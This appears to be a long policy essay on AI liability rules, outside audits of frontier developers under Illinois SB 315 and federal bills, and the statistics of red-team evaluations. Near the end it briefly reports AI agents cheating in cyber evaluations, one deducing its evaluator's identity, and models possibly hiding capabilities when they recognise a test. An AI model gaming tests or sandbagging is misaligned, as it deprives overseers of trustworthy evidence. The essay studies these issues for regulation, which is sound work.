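Ramakrishnan ends his defence of negligence by arguing for this kind of review. He worries mainly that the threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from looking for danger. A company that studies how its model might help someone make a pathogen produces documents that a victim's lawyer can show a jury. Car makers and drug companies face the same temptation not to look. He thinks it does more damage in AI, because some of the worst risks are still poorly understood and developers hold so much of the expertise and technology that hardly anyone else can investigate them.

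He adds that liability cannot properly deter harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer, and that the threat of liability might make matters worse. A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit could rush out a riskier model, since the profits might save it and another disaster would cost its owners little more.

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had changed his mind. He wrote that people still understood little about AI safety, but the dangerous capabilities were now emerging.

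Part of Ramakrishnan's original reason for caution still applies. A legislature can't sensibly write a list of precautions if nobody knows which ones work. He now recommends that it require developers to investigate, and give outsiders the power to check that they do so competently. He and Ball wrote in 2025 that reducing this uncertainty may be a frontier regulator's chief task for now. Ball would offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for the outsiders' access, while Ramakrishnan would simply require access. He also lists milder reforms, such as extra damages against developers that had hired no independent evaluators, but doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough.

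### The laws and bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) borrows much from both and adds a requirement for one.

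The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators do the review. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

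| Measure | Who gets reviewed | By whom | Against what standard | Effect on tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (enacted) | No compulsory outside review | – | – | No immunity |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The act's requirements, including the developer's own plan | Existing claims expressly preserved |
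| FRONTIER Act, July text: large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Independent auditor, yearly | The developer's own plan | No immunity for developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Licensed verification organisation, at least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No immunity for developers, near-immunity for assessors |
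| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Serious risks from the developer and its models | Ordinary negligence claims probably survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by government | New liability for models' unintended actions |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None |

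### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose a developer publishes a plan to ask its model 200 times, before each release, for help with a dangerous pathogen, and to go ahead if fewer than 20 answers would be useful to a novice. The testers get 15 useful answers. An auditor who checks compliance confirms that they asked 200 times, counted correctly and followed the rule, so the developer passes. An assessor who judges adequacy asks whether 15 is too many, and whether the testers knew enough biology to ask the right questions.

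Illinois requires only a compliance audit. The developer's plan must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the act sets no minimum level of safety. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements, and whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

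Such an audit is still useful. SB 3444, the abandoned immunity bill, arguably required a developer to follow its safety protocol only until release. Under SB 315, by contrast, a developer that promised to monitor accounts and then stopped would risk a penalty, and the next auditor would have a good chance of noticing.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also require each of the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The organisation would first need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, for which it would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the industry. It would then examine the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only internally. It would send each report to the developer and the government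 at the same time.

The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would then have a week to judge whether the response was good enough. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

The July text would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, blocking the assessor's access or ignoring the deadline for a response. But no clause plainly requires the developer to adopt the recommendations. It could reply on time that it disagreed, and the Secretary's emergency power would apply only if the danger was imminent. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's later revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

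The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having the government set the standards. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even internally, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the Act's measures would start after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, but would rely on private verification organisations.

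Anthropic's draft would require regular outside reviews and the same 72-hour warning, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reported. Hashim (2026) went further in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writing that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Both Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text would restrict other federal agencies' power to suspend models, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary's order take effect as soon as the developer received it.

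The White House accord is the quickest and least demanding of these measures. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards the companies must meet.

### What victims could still sue for

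SB 315 has the clearest savings clause, a provision that preserves other law. Under the clause, SB 315's duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. SB 315 also creates no private right of action, so only the state's attorney general can sue over a missing audit, for a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The hospital in the earlier example could still sue the developer for negligence, but not for breaking the audit law.

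The July text of the FRONTIER Act would likewise leave enforcement to federal and state attorneys general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the bill's ban on new state rules about disclosure, audits and incident reporting would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The exception for generally applicable laws should cover negligence, but it doesn't mention tort claims.

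That omission could complicate a suit about testing. If the hospital argued that a careful developer would have hired outside testers, the developer might reply that a verdict on that ground would amount to a state rule about audits, which Congress had forbidden. The reply is weak, because the duty of care applies to every business, but a clause like Illinois's would remove the argument. A state strict-liability statute aimed at AI developers would probably survive too, since paying for harm is not an obligation to disclose, audit or report. Trahan's revision would reduce the problem by letting stronger state laws stand.

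The July text does give the assessor immunity. If a model contributed to a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed organisation that had assessed it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes a financial reason to be careful, and leaves the government's power to revoke a licence as the main check on a lax assessor.

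These reviews would cover only part of the harm from misuse, which is another reason to preserve lawsuits. SB 315 and the July FRONTIER text both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on the hospital falls far short of those thresholds. Illinois's definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size in which a criminal directs the model throughout, while the FRONTIER Act would include help with a "cyber weapon" that was not publicly available. If developers gained general immunity by passing such a review, the hospital would lose its claim because of an assessment that did not cover its kind of case.

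### Whether there are enough competent assessors

The most practical objection is that very few people can do this work. Many of them have worked for the companies they would assess, which also raises questions about their independence. Under the July FRONTIER text, developers would have to hire an assessor starting a year after the government first licensed an organisation with room for a single client. If five developers were large enough to need an assessor and the only licensed organisations could take two of them, the other three could each face fines of up to $365 million a year through no fault of their own.

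A legislature could address a shortage of assessors by starting each developer's duty only when a licensed assessor was available to do the review. The July text already lets assessors subcontract to specialists, and it would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there were enough assessors. Illinois has given the industry about 18 months to prepare. Guaranteed demand should also draw people into the field, though perhaps not quickly.

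A shortage of assessors matters more if the review has to come before release. Under SB 315 and the July FRONTIER text, a developer can release a model while its periodic review is still under way, so a late report does not delay the product. Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, a queue for review would delay releases. Supporters may think the delay is justified for the most dangerous models, but it would give whoever controlled the queue a great deal of power. A shortage would also matter under a safe harbour, because companies that found an assessor early would get protection while equally careful competitors waited.

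Training more assessors will not help if they have no reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on methodologies that do not yet exist. This is a strong objection to any law that treats an assessor's verdict as final, but a weaker one to a law that uses reviews to find out what is going wrong. Even without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, an outsider with full access can notice that a developer skipped a test or ignored a warning. A compliance audit therefore needs fewer new methods than an adequacy assessment, and can reasonably start sooner.

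### Whether the review becomes a ritual

Even with enough assessors, reviews could become a formality, especially when auditors check a company against its own promises. SB 315 penalises a developer for departing from its own plan, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. If the plan promises 200 pathogen tests, running 190 would breach it, but a promise to test "as appropriate" would be very hard to breach.

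Publication should limit this a little. A developer in Illinois must publish any material change to its plan within 30 days and explain it, so outsiders could see it replace "200 tests" with "appropriate tests" and ask why. But this doesn't help if the plan was vague from the start. Under the July FRONTIER text, an assessor could call such a plan inadequate. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one's findings, which would make it riskier for an assessor to approve a client without looking closely.

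Supporters can also argue that preserving lawsuits gives developers more reason to keep testing after they pass an audit. Without a safe harbour, a developer that has passed may still have to pay for an attack that further testing would have prevented. Lawsuits therefore make it less dangerous to rely on a poor audit, although they cannot make the audit itself more thorough. Nobody yet knows how thorough Illinois's audits will be, because the first are not due until 2028.

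### Whether passing would still help in court

A developer without immunity could still show the jury a favourable review. SB 315 preserves other legal duties but does not require courts to ignore compliance, so the review would presumably count as evidence of care, though not conclusive evidence, much as under California's verification law.

How much the evidence helps the developer should depend on what the reviewer examined. In the pathogen example, a clean compliance audit would prove that the developer followed its rule about 20 useful answers, but the jury could still decide that the rule was careless. A bad audit would probably hurt the developer more than a good one would help, because it would be an outsider's list of the developer's broken promises. Courts in many states treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, if the statute was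 meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer might argue that Illinois's ban on private suits under the act prevents courts from doing this, though the clause preserving existing remedies suggests otherwise.

A finding that the safeguards were adequate would be more persuasive, but even that would not necessarily show reasonable care. The test in the July FRONTIER text is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits and $100 billion of expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if a $1 million filter could have halved the harm. A negligence court would ask why the developer had not installed the filter.

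Compulsory review would also help plaintiffs get evidence. SB 315 requires a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The act exempts the state's unredacted copy from freedom-of-information requests, but that would not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. The hospital's lawyers would know that a report existed and roughly what it covered. The developer could still dispute what the report meant, but it could no longer protect itself by not commissioning one.

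## How each liability rule changes the decision to test

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay for outside audits from 2028. Most other testing is still voluntary, and scholars disagree about whether the fear of lawsuits makes a company look harder for ways to misuse its model or discourages it from looking.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If a red team in the hospital case had found the criminal's trick before release, and the company's fix had turned out to be incomplete, the testers' report would probably be the hospital's best evidence against the company.

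Ramakrishnan describes two ways such a report hurts the company. It can help prove causation by showing that the model could do what the criminal needed. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages for recklessness. A developer that never ran the test may have been careless, but it is harder to prove that it ignored a danger it had not discovered.

The problem is old in cases about toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan cites Margaret Berger, who explained in 1997 why a company might rationally decide against testing its product and disclosing the results. He expects the temptation to avoid testing to be stronger in AI. Federal agencies can require makers of cars and chemicals to report hazards, but no agency has comparable power over AI developers. New laws in California and New York narrow this gap by requiring frontier developers to assess their own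 risks. But those laws mainly cover catastrophes, so they give a developer little reason to check whether its model would help someone attack a single hospital.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how both sides of a lawsuit can use the same tests. The parents say that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation. In its formal answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. The testing may win OpenAI the case if a jury believes the company, but it could increase the damages if internal documents show that staff distrusted the results.

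### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Strict liability ought to make testing safer for the developer, because red-team reports matter less under that rule. Ramakrishnan only partly agrees, because what the developer knew would still affect the amount of damages. Juries tend to award more for pain and suffering against a company that knew of a danger, and they could still add punitive damages. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks the drawback would be too great, because compensation for other losses alone can give companies too little reason to take care.

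His other reason concerns causation. When carelessness no longer matters, the dispute is mostly about causation, so evidence of it is more damaging to the developer. He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If a criminal uses the model on the company's own servers, the logs may show what the criminal did. If the criminal downloads the weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. The company therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court could at least hold that publishing them was careless. Under strict liability, that choice would not add to what the company owed, so nothing would offset the advantage of leaving less evidence.

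This is a fair objection to relying on strict liability alone, though it is unclear how much it matters in practice. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up much of the money it could earn by charging for access, and that loss probably matters more to many developers than what a future plaintiff could prove.

### The argument that records protect the developer

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, claim the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. They argue in part that choosing ignorance is risky. American courts can hold a company to reasonable practice even when its whole industry does less, as they did with the tugs that had no radios. They think NIST's voluntary risk management framework already describes reasonable practice for AI. A supplement to the framework suggests having a plan to halt any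 system that poses an unacceptable risk. They conclude that developers without such a plan already appear to be breaching their duty of care.

That conclusion is too strong, because NIST tells organisations to apply the framework to suit their needs and resources, and a victim would still have to show that the missing plan led to the injury. But the general point is sound. A company gains much less by not testing if juries treat a failure to test as careless in itself.

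The other part of the argument comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut spent several years studying security incentives. According to Kierans and colleagues, Decker and Rauhut's work with judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. A nuclear operator has to submit to inspection, so it can only choose between good records and bad ones, while an AI developer can often choose to have no record at all.

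Kierans and colleagues also report that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook what the researchers Juraku and Sugawara call "uncomfortable knowledge". This supports Ramakrishnan. If it could happen in an industry with inspectors, it could certainly happen in the AI industry, which has hardly any.

The two positions are partly compatible. A testing record should usually help a developer that fixed the problems it found, and should hurt one that left them alone. But a developer has to decide whether to test before it knows what the testers will find, so it will care about the average effect of having a record and how often companies without one lose in court. Too few misuse cases have reached a verdict for anyone to know either figure, so the rest of the argument uses invented numbers.

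### A worked example

A developer is about to release a model, and the following is true:

- There is a 30% chance that the model has a serious flaw that makes it easy to misuse.
- If it has the flaw, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use it to cause $500 million of harm. If the model is sound, or the developer has repaired it, the chance is 1%.
- Testing costs $2 million and always finds the flaw. Repair costs $5 million and always works, but the developer can't repair a flaw it hasn't found.
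- In a negligence suit, victims win 20% of the time if there is no test record and 50% of the time if there is one.

The last line assumes that Ramakrishnan is right and that a record does more for victims than for the developer.

If the developer releases the model untested, the chance of harm is 30% × 10% plus 70% × 1%, or 3.7%. The harm would be $500 million, so the expected harm, or the average over many such releases, is $18.5 million. Victims win a fifth of the time, so the developer expects to pay $3.7 million.

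If the developer tests and repairs, it pays $2 million for the test and, in 30% of cases, $5 million for a repair, which averages $1.5 million. The chance of harm falls to 1%, so the expected harm is $5 million. Victims now win half the time, which adds $2.5 million in expected damages. The total is $6.0 million, so the developer does better by not testing. This is a bad result for society, because spending $3.5 million on testing and repair would have prevented $13.5 million of expected harm.

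Under strict liability, the developer chooses to test instead. If victims always recover their whole loss, an untested release costs the developer $18.5 million. Testing and repair cost $3.5 million and leave $5 million of harm to compensate, for a total of $8.5 million.

Even given Ramakrishnan's two objections, the developer would stop testing only if having a record more than tripled the damages it paid, or if victims of an untested model failed to prove causation more than 54% of the time. Tripled damages seem unlikely for a company that repaired every flaw it found. Failure to prove causation is more plausible, especially when the criminal used downloaded weights.

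### How large a reward has to be

A legislature that prefers a negligence rule can instead make the test record more valuable to the developer. The table ranks the usual ways of doing this from weakest to strongest and applies each to the developer in the example, assuming that the developer tests and repairs any flaw. The effects in court are invented.

| Legal form | Assumed effect in court | Expected damages | Total with testing and repair |
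|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence of care | Victims win 50% of cases | $2.5m | $6.0m |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Victims win 30% | $1.5m | $5.0m |
| Affirmative defence | Developer usually proves it, and victims win 10% | $0.5m | $4.0m |
| Damages limited to $50 million | Victims win 50% but collect a tenth of their loss | $0.25m | $3.75m |
| Full immunity | No claim | $0 | $3.5m |

A limit on damages protects the developer more than an affirmative defence only if the limit is low. With a limit of $200 million, the developer would expect to pay $1 million in damages, twice as much as with the defence.

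In this example, only full immunity persuades the developer to test. The developer expects to pay $3.7 million if it releases the system untested, and testing and repair alone cost $3.5 million, so testing is worthwhile only if the expected liability that remains is below $0.2 million. To achieve that, a presumption would have to cut the victims' success rate below 4%, or a limit on damages would have to be under $40 million, which is 8% of the loss.

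The conditions of the immunity matter as much as its strength. When immunity requires both testing and repair, a developer that finds the flaw must spend $5 million fixing it to stay protected. If it leaves the flaw in place, it faces a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm and, if that happens, a 50% chance of losing in court. The expected cost is $25 million, more than the cost of the repair, so the developer fixes the flaw.

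If testing alone earns the immunity, the developer spends $2 million on the test and has no financial reason to act on the results. Expected harm stays at $18.5 million, the same as without a test, and the victims lose the $3.7 million they would have recovered under ordinary negligence. A certification scheme would have the same defect if a developer could keep its certificate without fixing what the auditors found.

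### The Texas and Colorado defences

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) comes close to rewarding testing alone. It bars a court from finding a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" through testing, including red-teaming. The clause does not require the defendant to repair anything. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in March and had done nothing about it when the state sued in October.

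A judge might reject that reading. The act separately gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it, and bars the suit if the company cures the violation and documents the cure. The legislature would have had less reason to include such detailed terms if discovery alone were enough.

The defence may rarely matter in practice. TRAIGA, which the Texas Legislature added to the state's business code as *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026 to people who develop or deploy AI in the state. It forbids them to build or deploy systems with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. Most violations by private companies therefore depend on intent. Red-teaming can reveal that a model encourages crime, but the company already knows whether it intended that result.

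TRAIGA also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, whether or not it tested anything, so the presumption gives companies no reason to test.

The defence would not affect the hospital's suit, because it covers only actions the attorney general brings under the act. Penalties in those actions are up to $200,000 for each violation the company cannot cure, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. Another clause protects a defendant when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way. Texas has therefore excused developers from these state penalties for misuse, but has not changed ordinary negligence claims.

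Colorado enacted a better-designed defence and then repealed it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with AI systems that discriminate in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. It gave an affirmative defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation through red-teaming, an internal review, or user feedback it had encouraged. The company also had to follow NIST's framework together with an international standard, or a recognised equivalent, and had to prove all this itself. Like the Texas defence, it applied only to actions by the attorney general and did not affect private claims.

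Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts on 1 January 2027 and has no red-teaming defence. Developers lost little by this because, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law also removes the duty of reasonable care, which was much of what they needed a defence against.

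The new Colorado law rewards ignorance in two small ways. A developer must tell the businesses that use its system about "known" risks and harmful uses, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to cure a curable violation, but need not do so if the company broke the law knowingly. These rules concern automated decisions about individuals, so they have little to do with misuse, but a misuse statute could easily repeat the mistake. Its drafters could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose risks they knew about or would have found through reasonable testing.

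### Penalties for developers that hire no evaluator

A legislature could make it more expensive not to test, instead of rewarding companies that do. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a victim wins a tort suit, the developer should pay extra damages if it had not hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to periodically investigate the relevant kind of risk. The extra money could go to the victim or the government. A developer that had hired experts only to study bioweapons would presumably still pay extra for the attack on the hospital, because those experts had not looked at hacking.

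For catastrophes, he would consider making the company's officers and directors personally liable if they had not hired such evaluators. Executives would then risk their own money even when the damage exceeded what the company could pay. The threat would be much weaker if the company could insure them or promise to reimburse them.

He lists two related ideas. A developer could owe extra damages for failing to discover or disclose a harmful incident. It could also face penalties after a catastrophe if it had not used a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The second idea would give companies a reason to study their rivals' safeguards as well as their own models.

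In the worked example, suppose the law triples the damages owed by a developer that hired no independent evaluator. An untested release now costs $11.1 million, while testing and repair still cost $6.0 million, so the developer tests. It also repairs any flaw it finds, because victims can still sue and leaving a known flaw in place would cost $25 million on average. Damages of about 1.7 times the loss, rather than three times, would be enough to make the developer test.

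The next table compares the developer's choice under each rule with what happens to the victims.

| Rule | What the developer does | Its expected cost | Expected harm | Harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Releases untested | $3.7m | $18.5m | $14.8m |
| Strict liability | Tests and repairs | $8.5m | $5.0m | $0 |
| Immunity for testing and repair | Tests and repairs | $3.5m | $5.0m | $5.0m |
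| Immunity for testing alone | Tests, repairs nothing | $2.0m | $18.5m | $18.5m |
| Triple damages if untested | Tests and repairs | $6.0m | $5.0m | $2.5m |

Immunity for testing and repair leaves victims as a group better off, even though they can recover nothing. It makes an attack so much less likely that their expected uncompensated harm is $5 million instead of $14.8 million. The lower risk doesn't help the victims of an attack that happens anyway, and triple damages would achieve the same level of safety while letting half of them recover.

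Developers would prefer the immunity, which lowers their expected cost from $3.7 million to $3.5 million, while the penalty raises it to $6.0 million. They might volunteer for a safe harbour but oppose a penalty, and at the higher cost some would not release a model. Like any exposure to liability, the penalty also leaves companies some reason to avoid creating evidence, which is partly why Ramakrishnan wants compulsory review as well.

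### Which assumptions matter most

The most important assumption in the example is that an untested developer rarely loses in court. If victims won 20% of their cases, the developer would refuse to test even if a record had no effect on its chances, because testing and repair would cost it $4.5 million in total, compared with $3.7 million without them. It would still refuse if Kierans and colleagues were right and a record halved the victims' chances to 10%, because the total would still be $4.0 million.

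If victims of untested models won a third of their cases, however, an untested release would cost the developer about $6.2 million. The developer would then test under ordinary negligence, even though a test record would raise the victims' chances to 50%. A court or legislature might therefore do much to encourage testing by treating a failure to test as strong evidence of carelessness. The dispute about whether test records help or hurt developers matters most when the victims' chances against a developer that had not tested are between these two cases. At 30%, for instance, the developer would test if a record made no difference to the victims' chances, but not if it raised them to 50%.

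If the possible harm were more than about $1.5 billion and the developer could pay for it, an ordinary negligence rule would be enough to make the developer test, because the reduction in risk would outweigh the disadvantage of having a record. The example is most relevant to harm that is serious but not enormous.

With immunity, testing leaves the developer only $0.2 million better off than not testing. If the test cost $2.3 million instead of $2 million, the developer would decline the offer and release the model untested. With the penalty, the margin is $5.1 million, so the developer would still test even if the estimates were much further off. The example leaves out legal fees, customers who pay more for a tested model, and developers who test because they don't want to hurt anyone. Including these would probably make testing look more attractive, at least for the best-known companies.

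The assumption most favourable to immunity is that the test always finds the flaw. Suppose the developer could instead use a test that costs the same but misses the flaw half the time, and that passing it still earns immunity. The developer would choose this worse test because it would pay for a repair in only 15% of cases, reducing its total cost from $3.5 million to $2.75 million. Expected harm would rise from $5 million to $11.75 million. Under triple damages, the developer would still be liable for flaws that its testers missed, so the worse test would cost it about $8.6 million and the better one $6.0 million.

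## What a red-team result can prove

The worked example first assumed that a test always finds the flaw, then that it misses half the time. Nobody knows the real miss rate for most kinds of misuse. Simple mathematics still shows how much a clean result can prove, and a clean result proves far more about common weaknesses than about rare ones.

### Common and rare weaknesses

Suppose every attempt to misuse a model succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a hundred, 300 attempts all fail only about 5% of the time. Testers who see 300 failed attempts and no successes can rule out a success rate of one in a hundred or higher with 95% confidence. In general, ruling out a rate of p or higher with that confidence takes about 3/p attempts, all of them failures,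 which comes to three million when p is one in a million.

A legislature might instead want to know how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that attacks never work or that they work at a particular rate. If they never work, 1,000 attempts are certain to fail. If they work one time in a hundred, the probability that all 1,000 fail is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, so a clean result raises the odds in favour of "never" by a factor of about 23,000. If they work one time in a million, all 1,000 attempts would nearly always fail anyway, so a clean result raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.001.

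| Suspected success rate | Clean attempts needed to rule it out (95%) | Shift in odds after 1,000 clean attempts | Belief that attacks never work, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 23,000 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.001 | 50.02% |

A one-in-a-million weakness can still matter. If criminals made ten million attempts a year, they would succeed about ten times. Ten extra scam e-mails would do little damage, but ten sets of working instructions for a pathogen could be a disaster.

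A clean red-team result offers little assurance against someone willing to try as often as the testers did, unless something stops him first. After 1,000 attempts without a success, testers can rule out a success rate above about 0.3%. But if the rate were 0.3%, a criminal who also made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to set an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk on a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or repackaging the same results cannot raise the ceiling.

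Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. Distinguishing p from half of p is harder than distinguishing it from zero. When p is one in a hundred, 1,000 clean attempts shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 150, compared with 23,000 when the alternative is zero. Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts. Within that limit, a clean result cannot even double the odds if p is below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate for help with biological weapons is that low, since nobody has reliable figures, but thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any category where it is.

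Testers could learn more from the same budget by counting near misses, such as answers that supply some of the steps in a harmful task, because these happen more often than complete failures. The count would be useful only if near misses predict complete failures.

One harmful answer can be much stronger evidence than a test that finds none. Kaur calculates that in a test of 520 prompts with a suspected harm rate of one in 100,000, one harmful answer carries about 266 times as much information as a clean result. At a suspected rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much as the single harmful answer. A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts on average, so a model that gives only one is probably safer than that. The developer still can't ignore the failure, because if testers can reproduce it, they have shown that the model can do the harmful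 thing, however many other tests come back clean.

Skilled red teams rarely work through a fixed list of prompts, because they adjust each attempt based on the last. Kaur therefore extends the formula by treating a whole campaign as one trial. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the campaign would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift them as much at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5, because the red team nearly always succeeds against either model.

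These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the 90%, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A statute could require developers to report that figure. It should also stop them from describing a hundred connected attempts by one expert as a hundred independent tests.

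### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the formula to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are big enough to catch a model with a harm rate of one in a hundred at least 95% of the time. But at a rate of one in a thousand, AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, would miss the problem 59% of the time. At one in ten thousand, even the largest suite would miss it 81% of the time.

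The suites are also poor at comparing two models. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had a rate of 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A safe harbour that rewarded developers for improving on last year's model would therefore need larger tests than one that set a fixed limit on the harm rate.

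The audit's harm rates are assumptions, and the suites measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a set of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows what tests of this size could prove, not how safe any particular model is.

Developers often publish too little for anyone to do the calculation. In nine of their public safety documents, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt, and one of the four prompts worked about half the time, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

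### Where the assumptions fail

Attempts are rarely independent. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 1,000 prompts fall into groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group. The standard correction that Kaur uses makes them equivalent to only about 294 independent prompts, just too few to rule out a harm rate of one in a hundred.

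The range of attacks tested matters more than the number of attempts. If the hospital attacker's cover story works half the time but no tester tries it, a million failed attempts of other kinds prove nothing about it. Kaur compared two test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A legislature could help by requiring developers to give licensed testers examples from accounts closed for misuse.

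A red-team result also depends on the form of the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may handle the fifth badly. Anthropic also warned that results can change with details as small as the order of the answer options.

Models can also behave differently during a test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put an AI agent in a sealed environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies. AISI has also found that agents achieve more when testers give them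 more computing power. A criminal with a bigger budget than the red team may therefore have a more capable system than the one that passed.

### Tests of the safeguards

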